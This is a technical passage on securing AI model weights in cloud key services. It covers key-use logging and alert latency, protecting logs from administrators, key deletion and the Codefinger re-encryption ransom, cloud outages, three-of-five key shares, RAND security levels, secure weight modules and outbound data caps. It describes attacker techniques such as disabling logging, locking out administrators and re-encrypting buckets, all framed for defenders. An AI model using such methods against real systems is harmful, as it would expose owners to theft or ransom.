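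Rules that check a caller's address need to account for how Google Cloud logs it. A loading server in the developer's organization appears with its internal address. A virtual machine without an external address in another organization appears only as "gce-internal-ip", so an unwrap with that label is suspicious in itself.

A standard compliance alarm isn't enough to catch policy changes. Cloudaware, a cloud management company, checks for a filter that matches only two commands, one that disables a key and one that schedules its deletion, and Resolv's attackers used neither. The developer should add policy edits, new grants and any use of ReEncrypt to the filter.

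A decoy could be a checkpoint of random numbers with an attractive name and its own root key. No legitimate program loads it, so alerts on its key should rarely be false alarms. Its key policy should let ordinary roles unwrap the data key, because AWS logs every successful call but only some failed ones.

The developer also has to make sure that these events reach the alerting system. EventBridge, the AWS service that triggers automatic responses, skips read-only events such as Decrypt by default. Customers can include them, but only through the AWS command-line tool or a configuration template.

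### Whether the alert arrives in time

Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured how long CloudTrail events took to reach storage in the accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for detecting intruders. Events took about two and a half minutes on average, and 99 percent arrived within just over five. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took over ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours.

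Events arrived more slowly in quiet accounts, and in a region with little activity, nearly every event took five minutes. Cox suggests that the first event starts a five-minute timer and CloudTrail delivers the whole batch when it ends. If so, the log event for a single unwrap in an account that holds only archived checkpoints would take the full five minutes to arrive. Cox wondered whether regular harmless calls would shorten the delay, but did not test this.

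At 10 gigabits per second, copying 1 TB takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. What an alert can prevent depends on what the thief still has to do after the unwrap:

| Work left after the unwrap | Time needed | Effect of an automatic response after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the thief already has the ciphertext | 0 | Too late |
| Send out a 250 GB compressed copy | 3.3 minutes | Too late |
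| Download the 1 TB of ciphertext | 13.3 minutes | Thief gets 375 GB, or 75 of the 200 shards |
| Send out 250 GB under a limit of 50 GB a year | 5 years | Prevents nearly all of the theft |

In the third case, the response has to cut off access to storage, because a thief who already has the unwrapped keys no longer needs permission to unwrap them. It also has to be automatic, because if an engineer needs 15 minutes to read the alert and act, the download will finish first. Automatic responses can go wrong, so it's safer to suspend the suspicious session than to disable the root key, which would stop every server from reloading.

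A careful thief will copy the ciphertext before unwrapping the key, which turns the third case into the first. The developer can then use the key logs only after the theft, to identify which model to treat as stolen and which credential the thief used. To prevent the theft, the developer must notice the earlier download in the storage log or delay the unwrapping. A delay is impractical for production servers, which need their keys immediately, but it can work for an archive whose root key is kept disabled. The system that enables the key could wait half an hour after each approval, so that an alert has time to reach someone who can cancel the request.

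### Protecting the log from administrators

An attacker with administrative access may try to turn off logging before using the key. On AWS, CloudTrail delivers events to storage through a setting called a trail. Customers can exclude all KMS events from a trail, and excluded events can't be added to it later. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, an administrator can exempt chosen accounts from data access logging, so an attacker could exempt only the loader role.

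AWS logs the command that excludes KMS events, and the developer should set an alert for it. CloudTrail's built-in 90-day history doesn't depend on the trails' settings, so it should still contain the excluded events.

A stronger defense is to keep the log in an account that the key administrators don't control. AWS offers an organization trail, which covers all of a company's accounts. Administrators of an individual account can see this trail but can't change or delete it, and by default they can't read its log files. The people who run the central account can do all three, so they should not also administer the root keys.

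The log storage should be append-only, with a retention lock that stops anyone from deleting or overwriting entries for a set period. AWS CloudTrail Lake also stores events immutably, but AWS closed it to new customers in May 2026. An encrypted log needs its own key. If it shared the checkpoint's root key, an attacker who disabled that key would also stop investigators from reading the log.

A hash chain makes changes detectable. Each entry's hash includes the previous one:

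```
hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n−1) ‖ entry(n))
```

In a hash-chained log, changing one entry changes its hash and every later hash. An administrator who can rewrite the whole file could recalculate them all, so the developer must regularly sign the latest hash or send it to a separate system. The developer can also use that saved hash to detect whether somebody has cut entries off the end. CloudTrail's integrity validation works this way, with signed hourly digest files that each refer to the previous one. Hash chaining can't be used to restore deleted entries or detect events that nobody logged.

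How much logging and detection a developer needs depends on the attacker. Against the amateurs at SL1, the cloud provider's standard log is probably enough once it includes key unwraps. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for keeping every copy of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems, which RAND describes as a prerequisite for many other controls. In practice, that means logging unwraps and storage reads for researchers' copies as well as the production checkpoint.

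Protecting the log from its own administrators becomes essential only at SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders. SL3 also adds manual monitoring of sensitive interactions, automated anomaly detection and decoys. SL4 requires hardware protection for the logs. An organization trail doesn't provide this, because it relies on the cloud provider's software and permissions.

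## Lost keys, key-service outages and malicious deletion

A root key can also become unavailable to its owner. In the running example, one 32-byte root key unwraps all 200 data keys. Without that key, the developer still has the terabyte of ciphertext, the manifest and every backup, but can't read any of the weights. The backups don't help because they contain the same wrapped keys. If the root key also covers other models and months of training checkpoints, those become unreadable at the same time.

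| Situation | Does the key still exist? | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss, such as a completed deletion | No | Another way to unwrap the data keys |
| Temporary outage of the key or identity service | Yes, but nobody can use it for minutes or hours | Servers that keep running, or a service elsewhere |
| Hostile denial, in which an attacker blocks access | Usually | A way to undo the change in time, and backups the attacker can't reach |

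### Waiting periods before deletion

Cloud providers delay the destruction of a key so that somebody can reverse a mistake. The rules differ in who chooses the delay and whether anyone can skip it:

| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault and Managed HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default | At least 24 hours for most keys, 30 days by default | 7 to 90 days, 90 by default |
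| Who chooses it? | Whoever schedules the deletion | Whoever creates the key | Whoever creates the vault or HSM |
| Can anyone skip it? | No | No | Yes, unless purge protection is on |
| Who can cancel? | Identities with permission to cancel | Cloud KMS administrators | Users with permission to recover keys |

On all three clouds, a key stops working as soon as somebody schedules its deletion. Google's delay before destroying the key is fixed once the key exists, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, so an attacker can't shorten it for an existing root key. On AWS, an attacker can choose a delay of seven days, but a developer could require the full 30 days with a policy condition described in AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*.

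Azure calls its waiting period soft delete. A deleted key can be recovered during this period, but a user with the right permission can "purge" it, which destroys it immediately. Purge protection, which is off by default, blocks purging until the period ends. Without it, an attacker with permission to delete and purge keys can destroy a root key with two commands. Microsoft suggests giving the purge permission to a separate, trusted role, but in Managed HSM the Crypto Officer role can both recover and purge keys.

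### Seven days with an administrator's credential

Suppose an attacker steals the credential of an AWS administrator who manages the root key of an archived model:

1. The attacker schedules deletion with a seven-day wait, and the key stops working.
2. The attacker edits the key policy so that the other administrators can't cancel.
3. Nobody loads the archive that week, so no program fails. AWS suggests an alarm for attempts to use a key that is pending deletion, but there are no attempts to trigger it.
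4. AWS deletes the key after seven days, or up to a day later.

An attack on the production key would be obvious almost at once. If 1,250 servers each reload the model every 6 hours on average, three or four would try and fail every minute. For an archive key, the developer needs an alert on the command that schedules deletion. The rule requiring a 30-day wait should also be in an organization-wide policy that the key's administrators can't edit, because the attacker in step 2 could remove it from the key policy.

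An attacker who only wants to stop the model, or to demand payment, has options that are easier to reverse:

| Action | How the developer reverses it |
|---|---|
| Disable the key | Enable it again |
| Change the key policy to lock out its users | Restore the old policy, through AWS support if nobody can edit it |
| Delete imported key material | Import the original material again |
| Schedule deletion | Cancel before the period ends |

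Imported key material can also be lost without an attacker if a customer sets an expiry date and forgets about it. Importing the material again restores access only if someone kept the original and the KMS key still exists. According to AWS, a new key made from the same material can't decrypt data encrypted under a deleted symmetric KMS key, because each ciphertext is bound to metadata unique to that key. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* says that customers can restore a destroyed version of an imported key by supplying the same material.

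A training job that wraps data keys with a downloaded RSA public key can keep doing so after somebody has deleted the private key. The job gets no error, and nobody will be able to decrypt the checkpoints it saves.

A developer may also delete a key believing that nothing needs it. AWS keeps no list of what a key has encrypted. Google recommends disabling a key first and watching the logs for failures for as long as the longest interval between uses, which is a year for an archive opened annually. Keeping a central inventory of which checkpoints depend on each root key is quicker.

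### Codefinger and ransom by re-encryption

An attacker can also deny access without touching the root key. *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), by the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, describes how a group that Halcyon named Codefinger did this to two organizations. The group had AWS credentials with permission to read and write files in S3. It used server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C), an S3 feature that encrypts a file with a key the caller sends in the request.

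Codefinger generated an AES-256 key on its own machine and had S3 re-encrypt the victims' files with it. Codefinger then scheduled the files for deletion within seven days and left a ransom note in each folder.

AWS could not recover the data because it no longer had the key. S3 never stores customer-provided keys (AWS, *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)*), and the log contained only an HMAC of the key, which doesn't reveal it. AWS also had trouble stopping the attacks as they happened. Its *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* (2025) reports that automatic measures blocked a high percentage of attempts, but that malicious requests with valid credentials are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones.

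Envelope encryption doesn't protect the running example from this attack. The attacker could encrypt the 200 encrypted shards again without permission to unwrap any data key. S3 would do this encryption internally, so a limit on outgoing traffic wouldn't stop it either. The attacker could also overwrite only the manifest. If its 33 KB of wrapped keys exist nowhere else, the whole terabyte would be lost.

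Halcyon wrote that there was no known way to recover the files without paying, but victims who had turned on S3 versioning could restore earlier copies, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025). Keeping old versions of a 7 TB training checkpoint is expensive, but keeping every version of a manifest costs almost nothing. Backups should be in a separate account, because an attacker with enough permissions could delete the old versions too.

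In April 2026 AWS began turning SSE-C off by default for new storage buckets, and for existing buckets in accounts that had never used it, according to *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026). An attacker who can change a bucket's encryption settings could turn SSE-C back on. They could also download the shards, encrypt them elsewhere and upload the result, though moving a terabyte takes longer and is easier to notice.

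### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud's services returned errors to customers around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report. Service Control checks the authorization, policies and quotas for every request to Google Cloud. Google had added a quota feature to it that didn't handle errors properly. When somebody entered a policy with blank fields, Google's databases copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

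Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the faulty feature within 40. The largest region, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because all the restarting tasks queried the same database at once, without random delays to spread out the requests. The same flaw can stall 1,250 loading servers. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reports that Google's interim figure for the whole incident was three hours.

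IsDown's *Outage in Google Cloud* (2025) lists the identity and access service among the affected products, but not Cloud KMS. Servers could still have been unable to get keys, because key requests depend on identity and access checks.

Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through when one of its checks breaks. This is reasonable for quota checks, but a key-policy check has to fail closed, because otherwise anyone able to crash it could unwrap every data key.

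### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's outage lasted longer, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 to 2:20 p.m. the next day, and was centered on its Northern Virginia region. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses for the DynamoDB database service. One copy, running late, replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address.

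The database was unreachable for almost three hours, and the failure spread to services that depend on it:

| Service | Effect |
|---|---|
| Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials | Errors and delays in two periods of 88 minutes each |
| Sign-in to the AWS console | Failures for about an hour and a half |
| Starting new servers | Failures or errors for about 14 hours |
| Servers already running | No effect on the servers themselves |

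AWS doesn't mention its key service, but a loading server without a valid temporary credential can't call a KMS, even when the KMS is working. Servers that use the AWS Encryption SDK's hierarchical keyring would have had a second problem, because their wrapped branch keys are stored in DynamoDB.

Some effects went beyond Northern Virginia. Customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, couldn't run queries with ordinary AWS user credentials in any region, because a defect made Redshift call the identity service in Virginia. Some administrators also couldn't sign in to the console in other regions. A spare root key in another region is therefore useful only if the identity checks needed to use it don't depend on the failed region.

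Key services themselves sometimes fail. Google Cloud's *Service Health* lists an incident in the us-west1 region on August 20, 2026 that affected Cloud KMS for 43 minutes and the identity service for 76 minutes.

### Running, restarting and saving during an outage

Servers already running the model need no key until they restart. At the same average of one reload every 6 hours, the share of servers that need a key within t hours is

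1 − e^(−t/6)

This comes to about 11 percent of the 1,250 servers (141) for a 43-minute outage and 39 percent (492) for a three-hour outage. The developer can lower these numbers by postponing updates and other planned restarts until the service returns.

Training is harder to protect because every new checkpoint needs a new data key. If the KMS doesn't respond, a job can stop and wait, continue without saving, or save in plaintext. Waiting three hours would waste $60,000 on 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each. Continuing without saving risks more, because a crash would destroy all the work since the last checkpoint. Saving in plaintext would leave 7 TB unprotected in storage, and the program shouldn't allow it.

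A better solution is to request the data keys for the next checkpoint in advance. The training servers then hold unused keys in memory for longer, but those keys don't yet decrypt anything, and an intruder on these servers could copy the weights anyway.

### Remedies and the theft risk each one adds

Most ways of surviving a lost key create another way to obtain it:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it adds for a thief |
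|---|---|---|
| Copies of the root key in several cloud regions | A regional outage | Another key policy to exploit in each region |
| Second wrapping under an independent root key | Deletion, or failure of a whole provider | A second service that can unwrap the data keys |
| HSM backups | Hardware failure, and some deletions | Encrypted copies that someone could restore to another HSM |
| Key shares held by several people | Loss of every online key | People to bribe, threaten or deceive |
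| Complete offline copy in a safe | Loss of every online key | One object that unwraps everything, with no log |
| Recovery drills | Backups that turn out not to work | A recovery key in use on a live machine |

Regional copies also slow down an attacker who tries to delete the key. AWS doesn't start the original key's deletion waiting period until the last copy has been deleted, so destroying all of them takes at least 14 days instead of 7.

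A key that the developer deleted on purpose can survive in backups. AWS doesn't remove keys from backups of a CloudHSM cluster, so a cluster restored from an old backup may still contain a deleted root key.

A second wrapping can do two opposite things, depending on how the developer arranges it:

```
nested:    Encrypt(root A, Encrypt(root B, data key))
parallel:  Encrypt(root A, data key)  and  Encrypt(root B, data key)
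```

Nested wrapping, suggested earlier as protection against a flaw in one vendor's HSM, requires both root keys to recover a data key, while parallel wrapping requires only one. Suppose each root key has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being lost and the same chance of being stolen, independently of the other key. Nesting cuts the risk of theft to one in a million but doubles the risk of loss to 1 in 500. Parallel wrapping does the reverse. An external key store uses nested wrapping, so deleting the AWS key makes the data keys unreadable even if the external key survives.

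For recovery, the developer wants the parallel version, with the second root key managed by different administrators and preferably held at another provider. If the same stolen credential can delete both keys, the second adds risk without improving recovery.

### A three-of-five share scheme

Offline recovery works best with a dedicated key pair. Training servers use the public key to wrap an extra copy of each data key, which they can do even while the KMS is down. The private key stays offline, encrypted under a 32-byte recovery key, and five people hold shares of that recovery key. An attacker who replaced the public key with their own could unwrap every new data key, so the public key belongs in the signed software image rather than in an editable settings file.

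The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to make such shares in 1979. To require three of five, a program hides the secret in a quadratic polynomial with random coefficients and gives each person one point on the curve. Three points determine a quadratic, while two don't. Here is a small example with the secret 42, in which all arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning that only the remainder after division by 97 counts:

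f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x²

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share f(x) | 64 | 3 | 53 | 20 | 1 |

The secret is f(0). Persons 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it as

f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 192 − 9 + 53 = 236, which leaves 42 modulo 97

Any other three people can do the same with different multipliers. If only persons 1 and 2 cooperate, they know the secret is 183 + f(3), but f(3) could be any number from 0 to 96. Each value gives a different secret, so they learn nothing about it. A real scheme uses a prime larger than 2^256, which makes each share about as long as the key.

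Suppose each person independently has a 5 percent chance of losing what they hold and a 5 percent chance of letting it leak:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of a thief getting it |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 5% | 5% |
| Five people each hold a full copy | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five shares, all needed | 23% | 0.00003% |

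Requiring three of five shares is the only arrangement here that reduces both risks. The figures depend on the holders being independent, so they shouldn't share an office, a manager or a password system. Whenever three people combine their shares, the complete key exists briefly on one machine. That machine should be offline, and the developer should replace the recovery key afterward.

A recovery drill should use only what would survive a disaster: the backup manifest, the ciphertext, the key-share holders and a clean server with no access to the production KMS. It will expose mundane problems, such as a holder who has left the company or a decryption library that no longer runs. Most drills can use a dummy checkpoint with its own recovery key. Between drills, each holder of a real share can check it against a stored hash without revealing it to anyone.

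### RAND's irrecoverable key policy

At SL5, RAND rules all of this out by calling for an irrecoverable key policy, which allows no alternative system for accessing or retrieving a lost key.

The argument for it is that the most capable states will attack whichever route is weakest, and a recovery system gives them a route designed to work when the normal controls don't. Key shares help less against such an opponent than the table above suggests. If an attacker had a 60 percent chance of bribing or coercing any given holder, the low end of what RAND's experts estimated for criminal groups, the chance of getting at least three of five would be 68 percent, which is worse than relying on a single person. A stolen model also can't be recalled, whereas a developer with the data and the money can retrain a lost one.

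The argument for recovery is that accidents and angry administrators are far more common than top-priority state operations. If a key can't be recovered, anyone who can delete it can destroy years of work. RAND's study covers the theft and copying of weights but not their availability, so its benchmark doesn't account for this risk. A strict ban may also lead engineers who fear losing a model to keep an unofficial copy, and a plaintext checkpoint on a forgotten disk is worse than any of the remedies above.

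Whether a recovery system is worthwhile depends on what a loss and a theft would each cost. Suppose retraining would cost $200 million, about what RAND cites for Gemini Ultra, and the system would remove a 1 percent yearly chance of losing the only checkpoint. It would then save an expected $2 million a year. If a theft would do $1 billion of damage, the system is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft. If a theft would do $20 billion of damage, because the model could help someone attack the public, the limit falls to 0.01 percentage points, and no one could credibly promise that a scheme that relies on people would stay below that.

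A model in wide use is hard to lose completely, because the servers running it hold its weights in memory. If the root key is lost while 1,250 servers are running the model, one of them could encrypt the weights under new keys and upload them in about 320 seconds. An archived model can't be recovered this way because no server has it loaded. The developer would need to have already approved a program that can export the full weights, and an intruder could use the same program to steal them.

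For most developers, who defend at SL2 or SL3, a parallel wrapping and a three-of-five scheme are worth the added risk, especially for archives. An irrecoverable key suits a model that would be dangerous if stolen and that the developer could afford to train again. Even then, several HSMs can hold the same root key under the same access rules. These copies protect against hardware failure and, on a narrow reading of RAND's rule, don't count as an alternative means of access.

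## Which attacks on weights the HSM boundary stops

Even if nobody can steal or lose the root key, it protects only a small part of the path from storage to the accelerators, because machines outside the HSM decrypt the weights and handle every later step.

### Where the keys and the plaintext are

With client-side encryption and no confidential computing, the running example has keys and weights in these places:

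| Place | Root key | Data keys | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and backups | None | Wrapped | Ciphertext |
| Network from storage to the server | None | Wrapped | Ciphertext |
| HSM | Plaintext | Plaintext, during the unwrap | None |
| KMS host | None | Plaintext, briefly | None |
| Loading server's memory | None | Plaintext, until erased | Plaintext while loading, and often afterward |
| Connection from the server to its accelerators | None | None | Plaintext |
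| Accelerator memory | None | None | Plaintext, 125 GB in each |

Only the HSM row is inside the boundary, and the lasting secret there is 32 bytes long. Outside it, the 10,000 accelerators together hold 1,250 complete plaintext copies of the model, or 1,250 TB. Confidential computing can protect the last three rows, but the processors and accelerators provide that protection rather than the HSM.

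### What happens to each attacker

The next table is for a system with a root key in an HSM, a strict key policy and a log of every unwrap, but no attestation and no limit on outbound traffic. "Slowed" means the attacker needs an extra step, and "recorded" means the attack works but leaves an entry in that log.

| Attacker | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thief of disks or backups | Stopped | The disks contain only ciphertext and wrapped keys. The thief has no identity that the KMS accepts. |
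| Outsider with storage access | Stopped | The files are just as unreadable over the network. The outsider can still delete them, or keep a copy in case a data key leaks later. |
| Holder of stolen credentials | Recorded | If the stolen identity may unwrap data keys, the KMS returns all 200. A network condition slows a thief who is outside the private network. |
| Insider | Slowed, and usually recorded | Most employees would need another role or a colleague's approval. Someone who already controls a loading server needs neither. |
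| Cloud operator | Slowed for an archive, unaffected for a running model | An archived checkpoint is only ciphertext until somebody unwraps its keys. A running model is plaintext on the operator's own machines. |
| Intruder on a loading server | Unaffected | The server has already decrypted the weights. |

Any key store that is separate from the ciphertext and rejects unauthorized requests would produce the same two "stopped" results, even without an HSM. The HSM adds protection when an attacker breaks into the key service itself, because the attacker can use the root key only while the access lasts. With a software key store, they could copy the root key and unwrap data keys offline for years.

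An intruder on a loading server doesn't need a key to steal the weights. The program that runs the model has to write them into accelerator memory and can usually read them back, so anyone who takes over that program can do the same. The intruder never calls the KMS, so the key log has no record of the theft.

*Tessera* (2026), a paper on protecting models in small devices, shows how little work it can take to copy weights from memory. The researchers ran three small models on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA computer for robots and similar machines. They recovered all the weights through an operating-system file that exposes physical memory, without exploiting any flaw. The Jetson's processor and accelerator share one memory, which makes copying easier than on a data center server. Encrypting the stored file would not protect the copy in use on either machine.

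### Why an ordinary HSM can't hold the weights

The obvious remedy is to keep the weights inside the HSM. An ordinary HSM is far too small and slow:

| | Ordinary HSM | Server with eight accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 3,200 AES keys, or about 100 KB (Azure Cloud HSM) | At least 1 TB |
| Data rate | 3.1 GB per second through the network port (AWS's module) | About 32 TB per second from accelerator memory |
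| Time to read 1 TB once | 320 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The accelerator figure assumes 4 TB per second per chip, which is realistic for current hardware. The 3,200-key figure is a product limit, not the capacity of the HSM's memory chips, but the checkpoint is about ten million times as large as those keys combined.

The data rate matters because a model that uses all its parameters must read all of them for each generation step. Each step produces one token for every user being served. The accelerators can do about 32 steps a second, but at the speed of the HSM's port, one step would take more than five minutes.

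An HSM would have to run the model as well as store the weights to keep the plaintext inside its boundary. Even a larger and faster HSM would expose the plaintext outside the boundary again if it only stored the weights and sent them to the accelerators.

RAND reached this conclusion in 2024. Its SL5 benchmark keeps weights on a completely isolated network except in production, where users have to reach the model. For production, RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface specialized for machine learning. Such a device would answer prompts without revealing the weights, just as an HSM unwraps data keys without revealing the root key. No such product existed, and RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

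### The secure weight module

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe such a device in more detail and call it a secure weight module. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society about what the field should work on. The module ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth. Two people who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent endorsement of the idea.

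The module would be an AI accelerator in a tamper-resistant case. It would differ from an ordinary accelerator in several ways:

- It could perform only the operations needed to run a model, with no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy data.
- One part of its memory would hold the weights and accept them only once. A separate part would hold inputs, intermediate values and outputs, and fixed pathways between the two would keep weights out of the second part.
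- An independent monitor would check that the chip was executing only valid operations.
- It would prove its identity and configuration before a developer loaded any weights.

The main benefit would be a smaller attack surface. A TEE depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Gekker and colleagues think its simplicity might also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has certain security properties. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary accelerator with billions of transistors.

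An intruder on the server beside the module could send it prompts and read the answers, as a paying customer can, but couldn't copy the weights.

According to Gekker and colleagues, leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the slowdown below 10 percent. Developers would also lose some of their usual debugging tools, because a detailed error report could leak weights.

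The hardest unsolved problem is that a model's answers reveal information about it. With enough answers, an attacker can train an imitation, a technique called distillation. Cryptographers spent decades working out which HSM operations are safe to expose, and nobody has done the equivalent for AI models. Possible defenses include returning only the most likely tokens instead of all the token probabilities, hiding the model's reasoning, adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. The first three also make the model less useful to honest customers.

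Tamper resistance is another open problem, because FIPS 140-3 was not explicitly written to address state attackers. A third is firmware, because the module has to accept security updates without becoming easier to attack, and each update may change the measurements it uses to prove its identity. Someone must also hold the keys that authorize the updates and any new measurements. In today's TEEs, this is usually the hardware vendor, which some developers and governments may not accept.

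The module also protects only copies used to answer prompts. Training changes the weights constantly, and researchers who study a model's internals need to read them, so the machines used for training and research would still need other protection. In the running example, the weights fill eight accelerators, so eight modules would have to exchange intermediate results over encrypted links.

### Decrypting only inside the accelerator

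The SL5 Task Force's draft standard takes a less radical approach. Thiergart and colleagues keep the general-purpose accelerator but move the data keys and the decryption into it. Each accelerator would keep the keys in its secure element, out of the server's reach, along with an identity key built in during manufacturing. Loading the running example would then work like this:

1. The accelerator gets the data key through attested release, in a form that only it can unwrap.
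2. The server passes the encrypted weights to the accelerator.
3. The accelerator blocks the server's access to its memory, then decrypts the weights.
4. It runs only signed code, and encrypts any result before the server can read it.

The server's memory would then contain no data keys or plaintext weights, so an intruder with full control of the server's operating system would get only ciphertext. The draft also requires encryption on the links between accelerators, and tamper protection for the accelerators' processing cores and memory, which handle plaintext.

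*Tessera* keeps the weights encrypted even in the device's main memory. Its prototype decrypts each 64-byte piece as the accelerator chip fetches it, so plaintext exists only briefly, on the chip. The projected speed of 22.1 GB per second is 98.4 percent of the limit set by the memory. That is encouraging for small devices, but the accelerators in the running example would need about 180 times that speed. The SL5 design avoids this problem by decrypting once during loading, but it requires physical protection for the memory.

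Current accelerators don't meet the draft's requirements. Memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the server's main processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and commercial security claims exclude physical attacks. Developers would have to negotiate these features with chipmakers years ahead, before the design goes to the factory. The draft lists whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question.

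Signed code is also not enough, because an intruder might combine harmless operations into a harmful one. For example, a permitted copy could move weights into an area that a permitted output operation then sends to the server. To prevent this, the accelerator's firmware could allow operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, the developer could merge operations into larger programs and verify that these don't leak weights, alone or in combination. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training and research.

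### Limits on outbound data

A limit on outbound data works even if every other defense fails. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model outputs, notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

The SL5 draft applies this to "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that contain every machine with direct access to the weights. Hardware would cap the rate at which data can leave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft leaves the cap itself undecided, so the following rates are only examples:

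| Outbound limit | Full 1 TB checkpoint | 250 GB compressed copy | 200 data keys (6,400 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 7 hours | Under 1 millisecond |
| 1 MB per second | 12 days | 3 days | 6 milliseconds |
| 100 KB per second | 116 days | 29 days | 0.06 seconds |
| 1.6 KB per second, or 50 GB a year | 20 years | 5 years | 4 seconds |

At 100 KB per second, for example, the full checkpoint takes 10^12 / 10^5 = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days.

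None of these limits would stop the data keys from getting out. The limit therefore also has to cover every copy of the ciphertext, including backups, unless the data keys stay inside accelerators where a thief can't reach them.

Legitimate traffic is a harder problem because the cap must be high enough to let it through. If each of the 1,250 servers in the running example generates 10,000 tokens a second at about 4 bytes each, together they send 50 MB per second, or 4.3 TB a day, which is more than four times the size of the model. A thief who used all of that capacity could send out the 250 GB copy in 83 minutes. Users would notice if their answers stopped for that long, but a thief who used only 1 percent of the capacity would finish in about six days. A cap works much better for an unreleased model with few users, since 100 KB per second is still enough for 25,000 tokens a second.

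Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit assumes a model much larger than its outputs. They suggest reducing the outputs by removing the model's reasoning from answers before they leave, or by sending out only summaries of results. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the text, which compresses much more than weights do. If the answers shrank to a tenth of their size, the cap could fall to 5 MB per second, and a thief using all of it would need 14 hours instead of 83 minutes to copy the weights. For the most capable models, the paper suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the model only answers short questions from a weaker model that writes the full text for the user.

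Other rules make the remaining capacity harder to misuse. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving a server match a request that came in. A thief inside the data center would then need an accomplice outside to send requests, and the developer could check the senders' identities. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defenses. It also suggests limiting transfers between internal systems, which could slow an intruder who tries to collect the weights on one machine before sending them out.

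Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company uses outbound limits and describes them as preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. At that stage they worked partly as an alarm, because a theft would show up as unusual bandwidth use and security systems could then block the traffic. Anthropic hoped eventually to lower the limits enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. It did not publish the rates it uses. One early benefit was that engineers had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why.

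According to the same report, Anthropic might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. A year later, in the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years but planned to keep studying them.

In 2025, Thiergart asked whether a model could serve users at all under SL5. The draft she co-wrote in 2026 allows only internal use, on a network with no external connections. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet, like the one in the running example, could not meet these requirements.
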